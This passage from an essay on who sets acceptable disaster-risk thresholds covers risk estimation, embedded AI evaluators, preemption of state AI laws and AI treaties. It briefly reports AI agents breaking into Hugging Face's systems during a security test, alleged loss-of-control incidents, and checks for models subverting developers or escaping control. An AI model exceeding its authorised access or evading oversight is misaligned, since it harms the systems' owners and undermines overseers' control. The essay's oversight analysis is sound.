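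The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Risk and Reason* (2002) that people overestimate dangers that are easy to picture and give too little weight to probability. An experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, published in 2001, supports him. Participants would pay about $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock, but only about $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid losing $20, they would pay $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%, which is much closer to the difference in risk. Sunstein wants trained officials and cost–benefit analysis to play a larger role, because money spent on a frightening but tiny risk could save more lives elsewhere.

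Sunstein's evidence is a good reason not to ask residents to estimate a valve's failure rate. It is a much weaker reason to let experts decide whether workers' deaths count towards the disaster. Training in probability gives nobody special authority on that question, and residents who misjudge how often valves stick can still be right about what the town should protect.

Khlaaf and Myers West report that Chauncey Starr, the engineer who inferred acceptable risk from past behaviour, believed a technologist's role in a democracy ends with quantifying the risk. He saw putting technical experts in charge of the decision as a sign of autocracy. This is a sensible limit on formal power, but engineers who only quantify the risk still decide whether a late closure counts as a failure, so the public also needs a way to challenge the numbers.

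### Ways to challenge an estimate

| Procedure | What a challenger can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Point out errors and missing evidence | The analyst or agency can often go ahead anyway |
| Publicly funded counter-experts | Produce a rival estimate | They need access to the operator's data |
| Public inquiry | Question the operator's witnesses in public | It is slow, and the government makes the final decision |
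| Science court | Cross-examine scientists on disputed facts | It excludes disputes about values |
| Judicial review | Ask a judge to cancel the decision | Judges rarely replace an agency's estimate |
| Published assumptions | Change an input and repeat the calculation | Nobody has to act on the new result |

Peer review is the cheapest of these, and it works best when reviewers can choose what to examine. The Lewis group's criticism of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study led the US regulator to withdraw its endorsement of the study's summary. But reviewers usually comment on the analysis they are given and may miss what it leaves out, as the five-year gap in the Brookhaven collider's safety case showed.

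Counter-experts can start from different assumptions. In 1978 the German state of Lower Saxony commissioned about 20 nuclear specialists, mostly critics from abroad, to examine a planned nuclear fuel reprocessing plant at Gorleben. They debated the plant's supporters in public the following spring. The state's premier, Ernst Albrecht, then declared that the plant could be built safely but was not politically feasible, and it never went ahead. The critics had helped to show how little public support the plant had, though they had not persuaded him that it was too dangerous.

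Britain's inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which sat for 340 days between January 1983 and March 1985, gave objectors more opportunity to question the operator. They could cross-examine the Central Electricity Generating Board, the state company that wanted to build the station, on both cost and safety. But the government refused to pay for their lawyers and experts, while the company could draw on its own staff and budget. The inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended approval, the government consented in 1987, and the station began generating electricity in 1995. The inquiry also led HSE to publish its limits on tolerable risk, which later critics could use.

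The American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz wanted a faster way to settle just the factual questions. He proposed an "institution for scientific judgment" in 1967, and a presidential advisory group developed it into a plan for a science court in 1976. Advocates for each side would list their factual claims, and their opponents would accept or challenge each one. Scientists from neighbouring fields would hear the evidence and rule on the disputed claims but make no policy recommendations.

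No government set up a permanent science court. In the late 1970s the governor of Minnesota suggested using one to decide whether a high-voltage power line endangered the farmers beneath it. The court never sat, partly because opponents wanted to dispute whether the state needed the line at all, which a ruling on health effects could not have settled. Kantrowitz's procedure also assumes that judges can separate facts from values, and Douglas's slides show how difficult this can be. The procedure might still work for a narrow question, such as how often a particular valve fails.

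Ordinary courts can overturn an agency's decision, but they usually leave the science to the agency. In 1980 the US Supreme Court struck down a strict workplace limit on benzene because the regulator had not shown that existing exposure posed a significant risk. The leading opinion suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death was clearly insignificant, while one in 1,000 might well be significant. It also allowed regulators to make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, and so to risk too much protection rather than too little.

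Three years later, the same court upheld the nuclear regulator's assumption that permanently stored waste would release nothing harmful into the environment. The judges reasoned that they should be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Courts may therefore be least willing to examine the estimates that most need to be challenged.

Publishing the assumptions behind an estimate lets people test it without a hearing. If the port town put its calculation online, a resident could enter both of the second engineer's assumptions and see the store's estimated risk cross the limit. *AI-Mediated Explainable Regulation for Justice* (Hofweber, Sudmann and Pournaras, 2026) proposes a more elaborate system, in which separate AI agents would represent the preferences of different groups and a published rule would combine those preferences into a recommendation.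 The system would make a new recommendation when the facts or the values behind the rule changed. A regulator could reject a recommendation, but might have to explain why in public.

Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has built such a system for regulation. Its agents could misrepresent the groups they stand for, and frequent revisions would make it harder for an operator to plan. The town could get much of the benefit from a public spreadsheet and a fixed date each year for reviewing objections.

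### When developers estimate their own risk

AI developers usually estimate the danger of their own models, which gives them a conflict of interest in every choice the analysis involves. A company that has spent billions on a model can understate the risk without falsifying anything. It can treat a borderline test result as a pass, or leave out a scenario because it seems far-fetched, and each decision may look reasonable on its own.

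Khlaaf and Myers West argue that talk of an arms race makes this worse. Because no public body has set acceptable risk levels for AI, they write, developers and AI safety organisations have set their own. Claims that the United States must stay ahead of China then make delay look dangerous and lower standards look responsible. The effect could spread beyond defence, because military safety standards influence civilian ones. They contrast this with Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project and supported President Truman's decision to use the atomic bomb, but who proposed his limits during a real nuclear arms race without loosening them to win it. They also argue that unreliable AI could weaken the forces it is supposed to strengthen.

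Even someone who believes in the AI race can accept part of this argument. Falling behind a rival might be a reason to tolerate more risk, but it does not make a model safer. Concern about falling behind therefore belongs in an open debate about the limit, where opponents can question it, and should not affect the risk estimate. Khlaaf and Myers West also make a contestable choice when they call existential risks speculative. Many AI researchers give extinction a probability of several per cent, and leaving it out of an analysis also favours developers.

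### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge in full. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise the same day.

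Within a week, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter calls for several evaluators with different views, access equal to that of senior staff doing similar work, and protection from retaliation. It would allow companies to redact reports only temporarily and only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. It also states that evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

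Anthropic's first choice of evaluator did not meet that last condition. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the company named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and would pay for the work directly. The two companies already ran a joint business group. Accenture's staff may do careful work, but their employer could lose a valuable partner if they wrote a harsh report.

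Evaluators' right to publish was harder to settle than their access. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over evaluators' reports in early October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text. The companies have a legitimate worry about trade secrets, but the details they most want to protect can be the ones that show how dangerous a model is.

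On 15 October Anthropic announced an agreement with METR that came much closer to the pledge. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish.

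Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the purpose is to close the gap between what the company and evaluators know about its systems. An earlier project with METR shows how much of that gap can remain for everyone else. METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

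Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details would help other developers go faster and so increase the danger. He may be right, but without those details the public has to trust METR's interpretation instead of Anthropic's. A second evaluator with the same access could at least show whether another analyst would interpret the evidence the same way.

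On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four AI research organisations that will act as assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can report any refusal by OpenAI to confirm something.

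The assessors also depend on OpenAI for contact with its staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who thinks a risk estimate is too low may not want to explain why under those conditions. OpenAI responded that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve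 the members of the assessors' teams. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

Even a good evaluator still faces the problem of inductive risk. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims for outsiders to verify or disprove. One claim Apollo will examine at OpenAI is that models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use. A search that finds no such attempt doesn't prove there were none, so someone must decide how thorough the search should be. If Apollo and OpenAI agree on that standard before the search, neither can adjust it to suit the result.

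Critics also question whether the evaluators are independent of the industry. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) traces staff who have moved between AI companies, evaluators and the charities that fund them. *Pt. 2* (2026) argues that the Forum's standard on conflicts of interest overlooks recent employment and pending job offers, and cannot stop evaluators from softening their findings to keep future access. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. Gyges considers METR too close to Anthropic and too small to be a meaningful check, and notes that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given.

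These ties exist partly because few people know enough to do the work. METR has also published conclusions that Anthropic had reason to dislike, including its rejection of the February argument. The power to revoke access is a more serious weakness, because it would remain even if every evaluator were independent. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cited as a precedent, have legal powers that a bank cannot withdraw. METR can report that a model may have crossed a threshold, but it cannot stop Anthropic from using the model.

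A lawsuit doesn't need the company's permission. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in the same week as the November announcement, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. If the case proceeds, the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over internal records, including any it would not have shown to an assessor. But such a suit usually begins only after something has gone wrong, which would be too late if a disaster killed everyone.

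## Which communities set the threshold, and how levels combine

So far the port town has set its own limit. But in some winds, ammonia released from the store would drift across the river to a village whose residents cannot vote in the town. Most of the farmers who use the fertiliser live even further away. Someone who accepts the estimate of the risk can still ask why the town should decide how much risk is acceptable.

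### Who has a claim to decide

| Basis of the claim | Who would decide about the store | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bearing the risk | Everyone the gas could reach, including the village | They may refuse something that many other people need |
| Gaining from the activity | The owner, the workers and the farmers | They may accept dangers that fall on others |
| Living under the rule | People governed by the town council | The council's boundary has nothing to do with where the gas goes |

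The all-affected principle is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. That includes both the villager who might breathe the gas and the farmer who might lose cheap fertiliser. The all-subjected principle gives a say to the people who must obey the rule, which is closer to how states work.

A vote cannot settle which group should set the threshold, because someone would first have to decide who may vote. The political theorist Frederick Whelan called this the boundary problem in 1983. States mostly avoid it by relying on borders set by past wars and treaties.

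In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin defended the all-affected principle but argued that it gives a say to far more people than most of its supporters expect. Suppose a region must put the store on either its north quay or its south quay. The decision will affect only the people near the chosen quay, so nobody can know who is entitled to vote until the vote has been held. Goodin concluded that the principle must include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. Since a group could put almost anything on its agenda, nearly everyone in the world would have a say in nearly every decision. He saw this as a case for some form of world government or, failing that, for limiting what states may do to outsiders and making states compensate outsiders for the harm they cause.

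In 1974, Robert Nozick questioned the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. If four men propose to a woman, her answer affects all of them, but none of them should get a vote on whom she marries. David Miller objected in 2009 that democracy works best among people who trust one another and settle many issues together, which people would not do if each decision had a new electorate.

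Both objections are weaker when the decision is about a disaster. The villagers have a much stronger claim not to be poisoned than a suitor has to be married, and a permanent joint board of town and village could build the trust Miller wants. When the risk is human extinction, Goodin's worldwide electorate isn't surprising, because everyone could die.

It would be absurd to let the whole world vote on a local hazard, so the region needs a cutoff for who gets a say. It could include anyone whose yearly risk of dying because of the store is above 1 in 10 million, but someone would have to choose that threshold too. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in 2010 that power should be proportional to what each person has at stake. A villager who could die would then have more say than a farmer whose fertiliser might cost 2% more. This avoids a sharp line between voters and non-voters, but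 villagers and farmers would probably disagree about how large each stake is.

### People who are not born yet

A decision about extinction, or about waste that stays dangerous for centuries, also affects people who do not exist yet and so cannot take part in it. Most proposals have someone alive today represent them. The philosopher Kristian Skagen Ekeli has suggested reserving some seats in parliament for such representatives. In a separate proposal, he would let a minority of legislators delay a bill until after the next election if it could seriously harm future people.

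Several countries have tried a weaker version, in which an official has a duty to future generations. Israel had a parliamentary commission from 2001 to 2006 that could delay bills by asking for time to comment. Hungary elected a commissioner in 2008 and reduced the post to that of a deputy ombudsman in 2012. Since 2016, Wales has had a commissioner who can make recommendations to public bodies but cannot veto their decisions.

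The Israeli and Hungarian offices were meant to protect people centuries from now, but they lost their independence or disappeared within a few years. Future people also can't correct a representative who misjudges what they want. Some might prefer a slightly more dangerous world with better medicine. But they almost certainly want to avoid a disaster that makes the planet uninhabitable, so a representative can speak more confidently about a threshold for irreversible harm than about most other policies.

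### Subsidiarity and nested institutions

Subsidiarity is the principle that a higher level of government should act only when lower levels cannot achieve the aim well enough. The Treaty on European Union applies it to the powers the Union shares with its members, and gives the "scale or effects" of an action as a reason to move it to a higher level. For a disaster threshold, the relevant scale is how far the harm would spread. The town and the village could set a limit for the ammonia store through a joint board, but no country can protect itself alone from a pandemic that starts abroad.

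The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage shared resources without either privatising them or handing them to a central government. One of her examples in *Governing the Commons* (1990) is a federation of nine irrigation societies in the Philippines. The federation looks after the dam they all use, and each society runs its own canals. Ostrom found that big systems that lasted typically had small organisations nested inside larger ones, as in this federation, and rules that most of the people living under them could help to change.

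If one of her irrigation societies takes too much water, its neighbours see their fields dry out and can change the rules before the next season. But a town that sets its limit for a rare disaster a hundred times too high may see nothing wrong for centuries, so a higher level cannot rely on local mistakes showing up in time.

### Three ways to combine levels

A higher level can set a minimum strictness that lower levels may exceed, a maximum strictness that they may not exceed, or a total allowed probability of disaster that it divides among them. American lawyers call the minimum a floor and the maximum a ceiling. These terms are confusing here because a floor on strictness sets the highest probability of disaster allowed.

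Suppose a nation chooses 1 in 100,000 a year as its figure for ammonia stores.

| What the nation's figure means | A town wants 1 in 1,000,000 | A town wants 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum strictness | Allowed | Refused |
| Maximum strictness | Refused | Allowed |
| Both at once | Refused | Refused |
| The town's share of a budget | Allowed, and the rest is free for other towns | Allowed only if other towns give up part of their shares |

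European Union law uses both kinds of limit. Member states may generally adopt stricter environmental protections than the Union's, but they cannot bar cars that meet the Union's common technical standards.

A minimum strictness is needed because harm can spread beyond the place that permits it, and a maximum mainly because benefits can spread too. If the town bans the store, it avoids the danger but farmers elsewhere go without fertiliser, and if every port does the same, no one gets any. A nation could respond by limiting how strict towns can be, or by paying one town to accept the store.

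A risk budget is useful when many acceptable local risks add up to an unacceptable total. If 50 ports each allow a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster a year, every town gets the level of safety it chose, but the nation can expect a disaster about once in 2,000 years. Dividing a stricter national total equally among the ports would favour small ones, while dividing it by tonnage would favour those that already handle the most ammonia. Letting ports trade their shares would put the ammonia stores where they are most valuable, which may also be where residents are poor enough to accept more risk for little money.

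### When one community can expose all the others

In this hypothetical example, ten nations each limit the yearly probability that the same dangerous activity causes a disaster, and each operates at its limit. Nine set the limit at 1 in a million, and the tenth sets it at 1 in 100. The table shows the yearly probability that a disaster strikes the people of one of the nine cautious nations.

| Limits | If harm stays where it starts | If any disaster reaches everyone |
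|---|---|---|
| Nine at 1 in 1,000,000, one at 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0009% |
| The nine tighten to 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1.00009% |
| The tenth adopts 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% |

Each nation gets the safety it chose when harm stays local, but when harm spreads everywhere, the nine cautious nations also face the tenth nation's annual risk of 1 in 100. Closing all their own sites would lower their risk by less than a thousandth. If the tenth nation adopted their limit, the risk would fall by a factor of 1,000, and the chance of disaster over 50 years would drop from 39% to 0.05%.

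Local autonomy is therefore much less useful for disasters that spread. The cautious nations can still tighten their own limits, which makes nobody less safe but barely protects them. A nation that loosens its limit, however, also decides the risk for the other nine, and it may be tempted to do so because it gets most of the benefit and bears only part of the harm. Every nation capable of causing such a disaster therefore has to be held to a minimum strictness.

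Honest mistakes have the same effect. Suppose a technology is too dangerous to use, and each of ten regulators has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one permits it is 65%. The most optimistic regulator effectively decides for the whole world, even if nobody is reckless. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse.

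One reply is that a single global limit concentrates power and error. Replacing ten regulators with one that has the same 10% error rate would cut the chance of wrongly permitting the technology from 65% to 10%. But suppose the technology is safe and would cure a common disease. Ten independent regulators would almost never all ban it by mistake, so patients somewhere would get the cure and the other regulators could learn from the result. A single regulator would have a 10% chance of depriving everyone of it. Whether wrongful permission or a wrongful ban matters more depends on whether people can recover from the mistake, and a ban can be lifted, unlike an extinction. In practice, regulators read the same studies, so their errors would be less independent than in this example.

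Arithmetic is less help in answering the worry about power. Officials who control the only permitted limit could use it to protect their own country's companies, and a dissatisfied developer would have no other regulator to turn to. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues against a central government regulator on practical and political grounds. It proposes that government authorise several private bodies that compete to certify AI developers, with safeguards against a race to the bottom. Such competition can coexist with a common limit if the bodies compete over how to check compliance and not over how much risk to allow.

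### Dutch dikes

Floods fall between the two extremes, because a broken dike can drown people well beyond the village that neglected it. On the night of the 1953 flood, a dike along the Hollandse IJssel began to give way, and a skipper steered his barge into the gap to block it. If the dike had failed completely, water could have reached an area where about three million people lived.

At the time, more than 2,500 water boards looked after Dutch dikes and drainage, some of them dating from the Middle Ages, before the Dutch state existed. Within weeks of the flood, the government appointed the Delta Committee, for which van Dantzig developed his method of weighing dike costs against flood damage. The committee recommended that dikes in the densely populated west withstand a water level expected once in 10,000 years. The standard for less populated parts of the coast was once in 4,000 years,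 and most of the land along the big rivers later got a standard of once in 1,250 years. Parliament wrote these standards into law in 1996.

New national standards that took effect in 2017 limit the probability of a flood instead of the height of the water, which matters because a dike can fail from seepage long before water flows over it. Each stretch of dike has an alert value, at which the water board must report that the dike will need strengthening, and a somewhat looser limit that the flood probability must not exceed. Most alert values lie between 1 in 300 and 1 in 100,000 a year, but the value for the dike beside the Borssele nuclear plant is 1 in 1,000,000.

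The standards also require that by 2050 nobody living behind the main dikes face more than a 1 in 100,000 yearly risk of drowning in a flood. Richer and more crowded areas can still get stronger dikes, but this limit gives poor farming districts a minimum level of protection that van Dantzig's formula did not.

There are now 21 water boards, and residents elect most of their members. The boards levy their own taxes, inspect the dikes and make important choices about reinforcement, such as whether to raise a dike, widen it or give the river more room, but they do not choose the national standard. The state pays half the cost of most reinforcements, all the boards together pay another 40%, and the board doing the work pays the remaining 10%. Taxpayers therefore help fund dikes that do not protect them, which gives them a claim to help decide how safe those dikes should be. This is another argument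 for setting the standard nationally.

### Dutch hazardous plants

Dutch municipalities had more freedom over chemical plants than water boards had over dikes. In May 2000 a fireworks warehouse exploded in a residential part of Enschede, killing 23 people and injuring about 950. A national decree of 2004 then set a firm limit on individual risk, barring new homes where a hazardous site would expose a person to a yearly risk of death above one in a million.

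For accidents that could kill many people, the decree used a guide value of 10⁻³/N² a year, where N is the minimum number of deaths. Suppose a council wanted to build flats near a plant, and this would bring the probability of an accident killing 200 or more people to 1 in 10 million a year. The guide value for 200 deaths is 1 in 40 million, so the plan would exceed it fourfold. The council could still approve the flats, but it had to explain why, consider safer alternatives and ask the regional emergency services for advice.

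Splitting the decision this way makes sense because the firm limit protects each resident from a majority that would sacrifice a few people for cheaper housing, while the council weighs the remaining danger against local needs. But most future residents of the flats don't live in the municipality yet, so the people most at risk can't vote for the council that approves the plan. The council may also earn money from selling the land.

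The Environment and Planning Act replaced this system in January 2024. It kept the individual limit but dropped the duty to test plans against the guide value. Maps now show "attention areas" where a fire, explosion or poisonous cloud could kill people even indoors. The council decides whether to keep vulnerable buildings out of these areas or require protection such as stronger glass. Councillors can read a map more easily than an F–N line, but the areas depend mainly on how far the harm would reach. Two plants can therefore have the same area even if an accident at one is ten times as likely.

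### Minnesota against the Atomic Energy Commission

In May 1969 Minnesota's pollution agency issued a waste permit for a nuclear plant at Monticello, on the Mississippi about 40 miles upstream of Minneapolis and St Paul. The permit limited radioactive releases much more strictly than the federal Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) did, allowing roughly a fiftieth of the federal amount for gases from the stack. The plant's owner, Northern States Power, sued.

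In *Northern States Power Co. v. Minnesota* (1970), the company and the state agreed that the nuclear plant could not start running without breaking some of the state's conditions, and that trying to meet them would require specially designed equipment. They also agreed not to argue about which standard protected the public adequately. The federal district judge in Minnesota therefore decided only who had the authority to set the limit, and ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission alone did. The attorneys general of seven states had supported Minnesota.

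The Eighth Circuit appeals court agreed by two votes to one in *Northern States Power Company v. the State of Minnesota* (1971), and the Supreme Court affirmed the result in 1972. The majority relied partly on a 1959 congressional report. Under that report, states could take over regulating radioisotopes, whose hazard was "local and limited", but reactors would stay under exclusive federal control because they were more dangerous.

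That division only partly fits subsidiarity, because the danger of reactors justifies a national minimum but doesn't explain why a state may not set a stricter limit. The court instead pointed to the benefits of nuclear power. Monticello supplied an electricity grid that crossed state lines, and the judges feared that states might be "so overprotective in the area of health and safety" that they held back nuclear power. The dissenting judge would have let states add to the federal standard, since Congress had never clearly forbidden it.

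The AEC was also a questionable choice as the only body allowed to set the limit, because Congress had told it to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and separated the two jobs. Throughout this period, states could regulate nuclear plants for reasons other than radiation, and in 1983 the Supreme Court let California block new ones on economic grounds.

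The trial judge had written that anyone who found the federal limits too weak should turn to the AEC or Congress, and both eventually acted. In June 1971, while the appeal was pending, the AEC proposed design guidelines that would keep doses for people living near a plant to about 1% of the existing limit. Its successor adopted a version of them in 1975. In 1977 Congress let states set stricter limits on radioactive releases into the air. Minnesota's challenge was only one of several pressures on the AEC, but it is a reason to value lower levels that can propose a different limit. Without such proposals, fewer people might have asked whether a plant could meet a stricter limit than the federal one.

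### State AI laws and federal override

Since 2025 American politicians have argued over whether federal law should override, or "preempt", state laws on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) describes the next attempt, in which President Trump declared in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" and a month later signed an executive order on a national framework. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" laws.

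In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws on AI developers' liability but not to create a new federal agency to write rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). The proposal would have taken power from the states without giving any new body the job of deciding how much risk is acceptable.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a bipartisan draft AI bill in June proposed suspending state laws for three years. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the bill would turn the current floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the suspension.

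A narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for independent audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as the bill's targets. In place of those laws, private verifiers licensed by the government would check whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Under this bill, California would have to accept a limit that nobody had stated, whereas Minnesota knew which federal number it had to accept.

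The bill changed direction after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Trahan, the Democrat who wrote it with the Republican Jay Obernolte, released a revised outline on 19 November that would override only state laws less protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

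Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". If federal law required yearly audits and a state required faster incident reports but no audits, a court would have to compare two different kinds of protection. Probability limits would be easier to compare, because a state limit of 1 in 1,000,000 is stricter than a federal limit of 1 in 100,000 for the same defined disaster.

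Numerical limits would also weaken one of the industry's arguments. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told a December panel that state laws can impose conflicting requirements on companies. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) gives his example of laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. Probability limits don't conflict in this way, because a developer that meets the strictest limit meets all the others. States could still require incompatible ways of calculating the probability, so a common federal method would be useful even if each state chose its own limit.

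The industry's figures provide little information about catastrophic risk in particular. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, but those counts include AI bills of every kind, while Trahan's office named only three state safety laws. CCIA also estimates that federal override would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government by 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

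The industry has a better argument about who gets to decide. Many leading AI companies have their headquarters in California, so a strict limit there could shape products used across the country, although most Americans can't vote in California. Northern States Power's customers in other states could have made the same complaint. But a lax limit in one state would also expose people elsewhere to risk, and they couldn't vote against it either. A national minimum standard would address the problem of lax limits, but only a national cap on how strict state limits can be would fully address the industry's complaint.

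Governors from both parties favour a division of authority close to subsidiarity. In PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*, the National Governors Association asks Washington to oversee national and international risks while states govern how people use AI in areas they already regulate. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, proposed a similar split to the December panel, leaving children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. Yet his own 2026 bill would have made developers of the largest models publish safety plans, and he explained that states had stepped in because Congress had not acted. Subsidiarity is a weak reason to keep lower levels out when a higher level claims responsibility for a risk but does not act.

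The European Union's AI Act bars member states from adding their own restrictions on the development, sale or use of the AI systems it covers, unless the Act allows them. A member state that wanted a stricter limit than the Act allows would have to persuade the rest of the Union to change it.

### Treaties and national safety institutes

The same arithmetic applies to a US federal limit when other countries set their own. If American developers together kept the yearly probability of a global AI disaster to 1 in a million while another country allowed 1 in 100, Americans would still face about 1 in 100.

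Scher, Abecassis and colleagues make this argument for a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, another country would catch up within perhaps a couple of years. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

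The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's Executive Council and could admit others later. Scher and colleagues want few members so that the council can change the limits quickly as AI improves. But only about a fifth of the world's people live in those two countries. The others could face sanctions for breaking a limit they had no part in setting, which violates both the all-subjected and all-affected principles. The proposal's defenders can reply that without a treaty, a handful of companies decide for everyone, and the public in most countries has even less say.

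Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty creates some risk of authoritarian control, though they think the risk is greater without it. Inspectors would need to know where nearly all advanced AI chips are and what people use them for, and a government could abuse that knowledge. One safeguard would be to let every member inspect the others, as the proposal does for the two leading powers, so that no single agency controls the evidence.

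Other advocates of a treaty would allow AI development to continue until it came too close to a loss of human control, and would let national AI safety institutes judge when it had. These institutes are public bodies that test AI models, so they have the necessary expertise and do not depend on AI companies for their existence, but they do depend on their governments. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States replaced "safety" in its institute's name with "standards and innovation".

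Under this plan, the institutes would also both measure how close a model is to escaping control and decide how close is too close. They are well suited to the first job, but the second is a value judgement. If each institute drew its own line, the most permissive one would set the world's risk, just as the tenth nation did. Governments could avoid this by agreeing on a limit first and leaving the institutes to test models against it. Some advocates have suggested 0.002% a year as an example, but governments would still need to say whether that limit covers each developer or all of them together.

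## How people could vote on a threshold

After a community decides who may vote, it must combine the voters' answers into one limit. Suppose each of the five members of the port town's council writes down the highest yearly probability of an ammonia disaster that they would accept.

| Councillor | Highest acceptable probability per year |
|---|---|
| Ana | 1 in 100 (10⁻²) |
| Ben | 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) |
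| Carla | 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) |
| Dev | 1 in 1,000,000 (10⁻⁶) |
| Eva | Zero |

The limit depends on how the council combines the five votes. The median is Carla's 1 in 100,000. The mean is about 2 × 10⁻³, or 1 in 495, almost entirely because of Ana's vote. That is 200 times looser than the median and would permit an ammonia store that kills 100 people about once in 500 years. If the limit has to satisfy everyone, it is Eva's zero, and no store can open.

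### Why a majority settles on the median

The Scottish economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the median can win a majority vote against any other number if voters have single-peaked preferences. Preferences are single-peaked when each voter has a favourite value and likes other values less the further they are from it in either direction. Carla, Dev and Eva would vote against loosening the limit from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20,000, and Ana, Ben and Carla would vote against tightening it to 1 in 500,000. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, consider single-peaked preferences a natural assumption when people vote on a numerical quantity.

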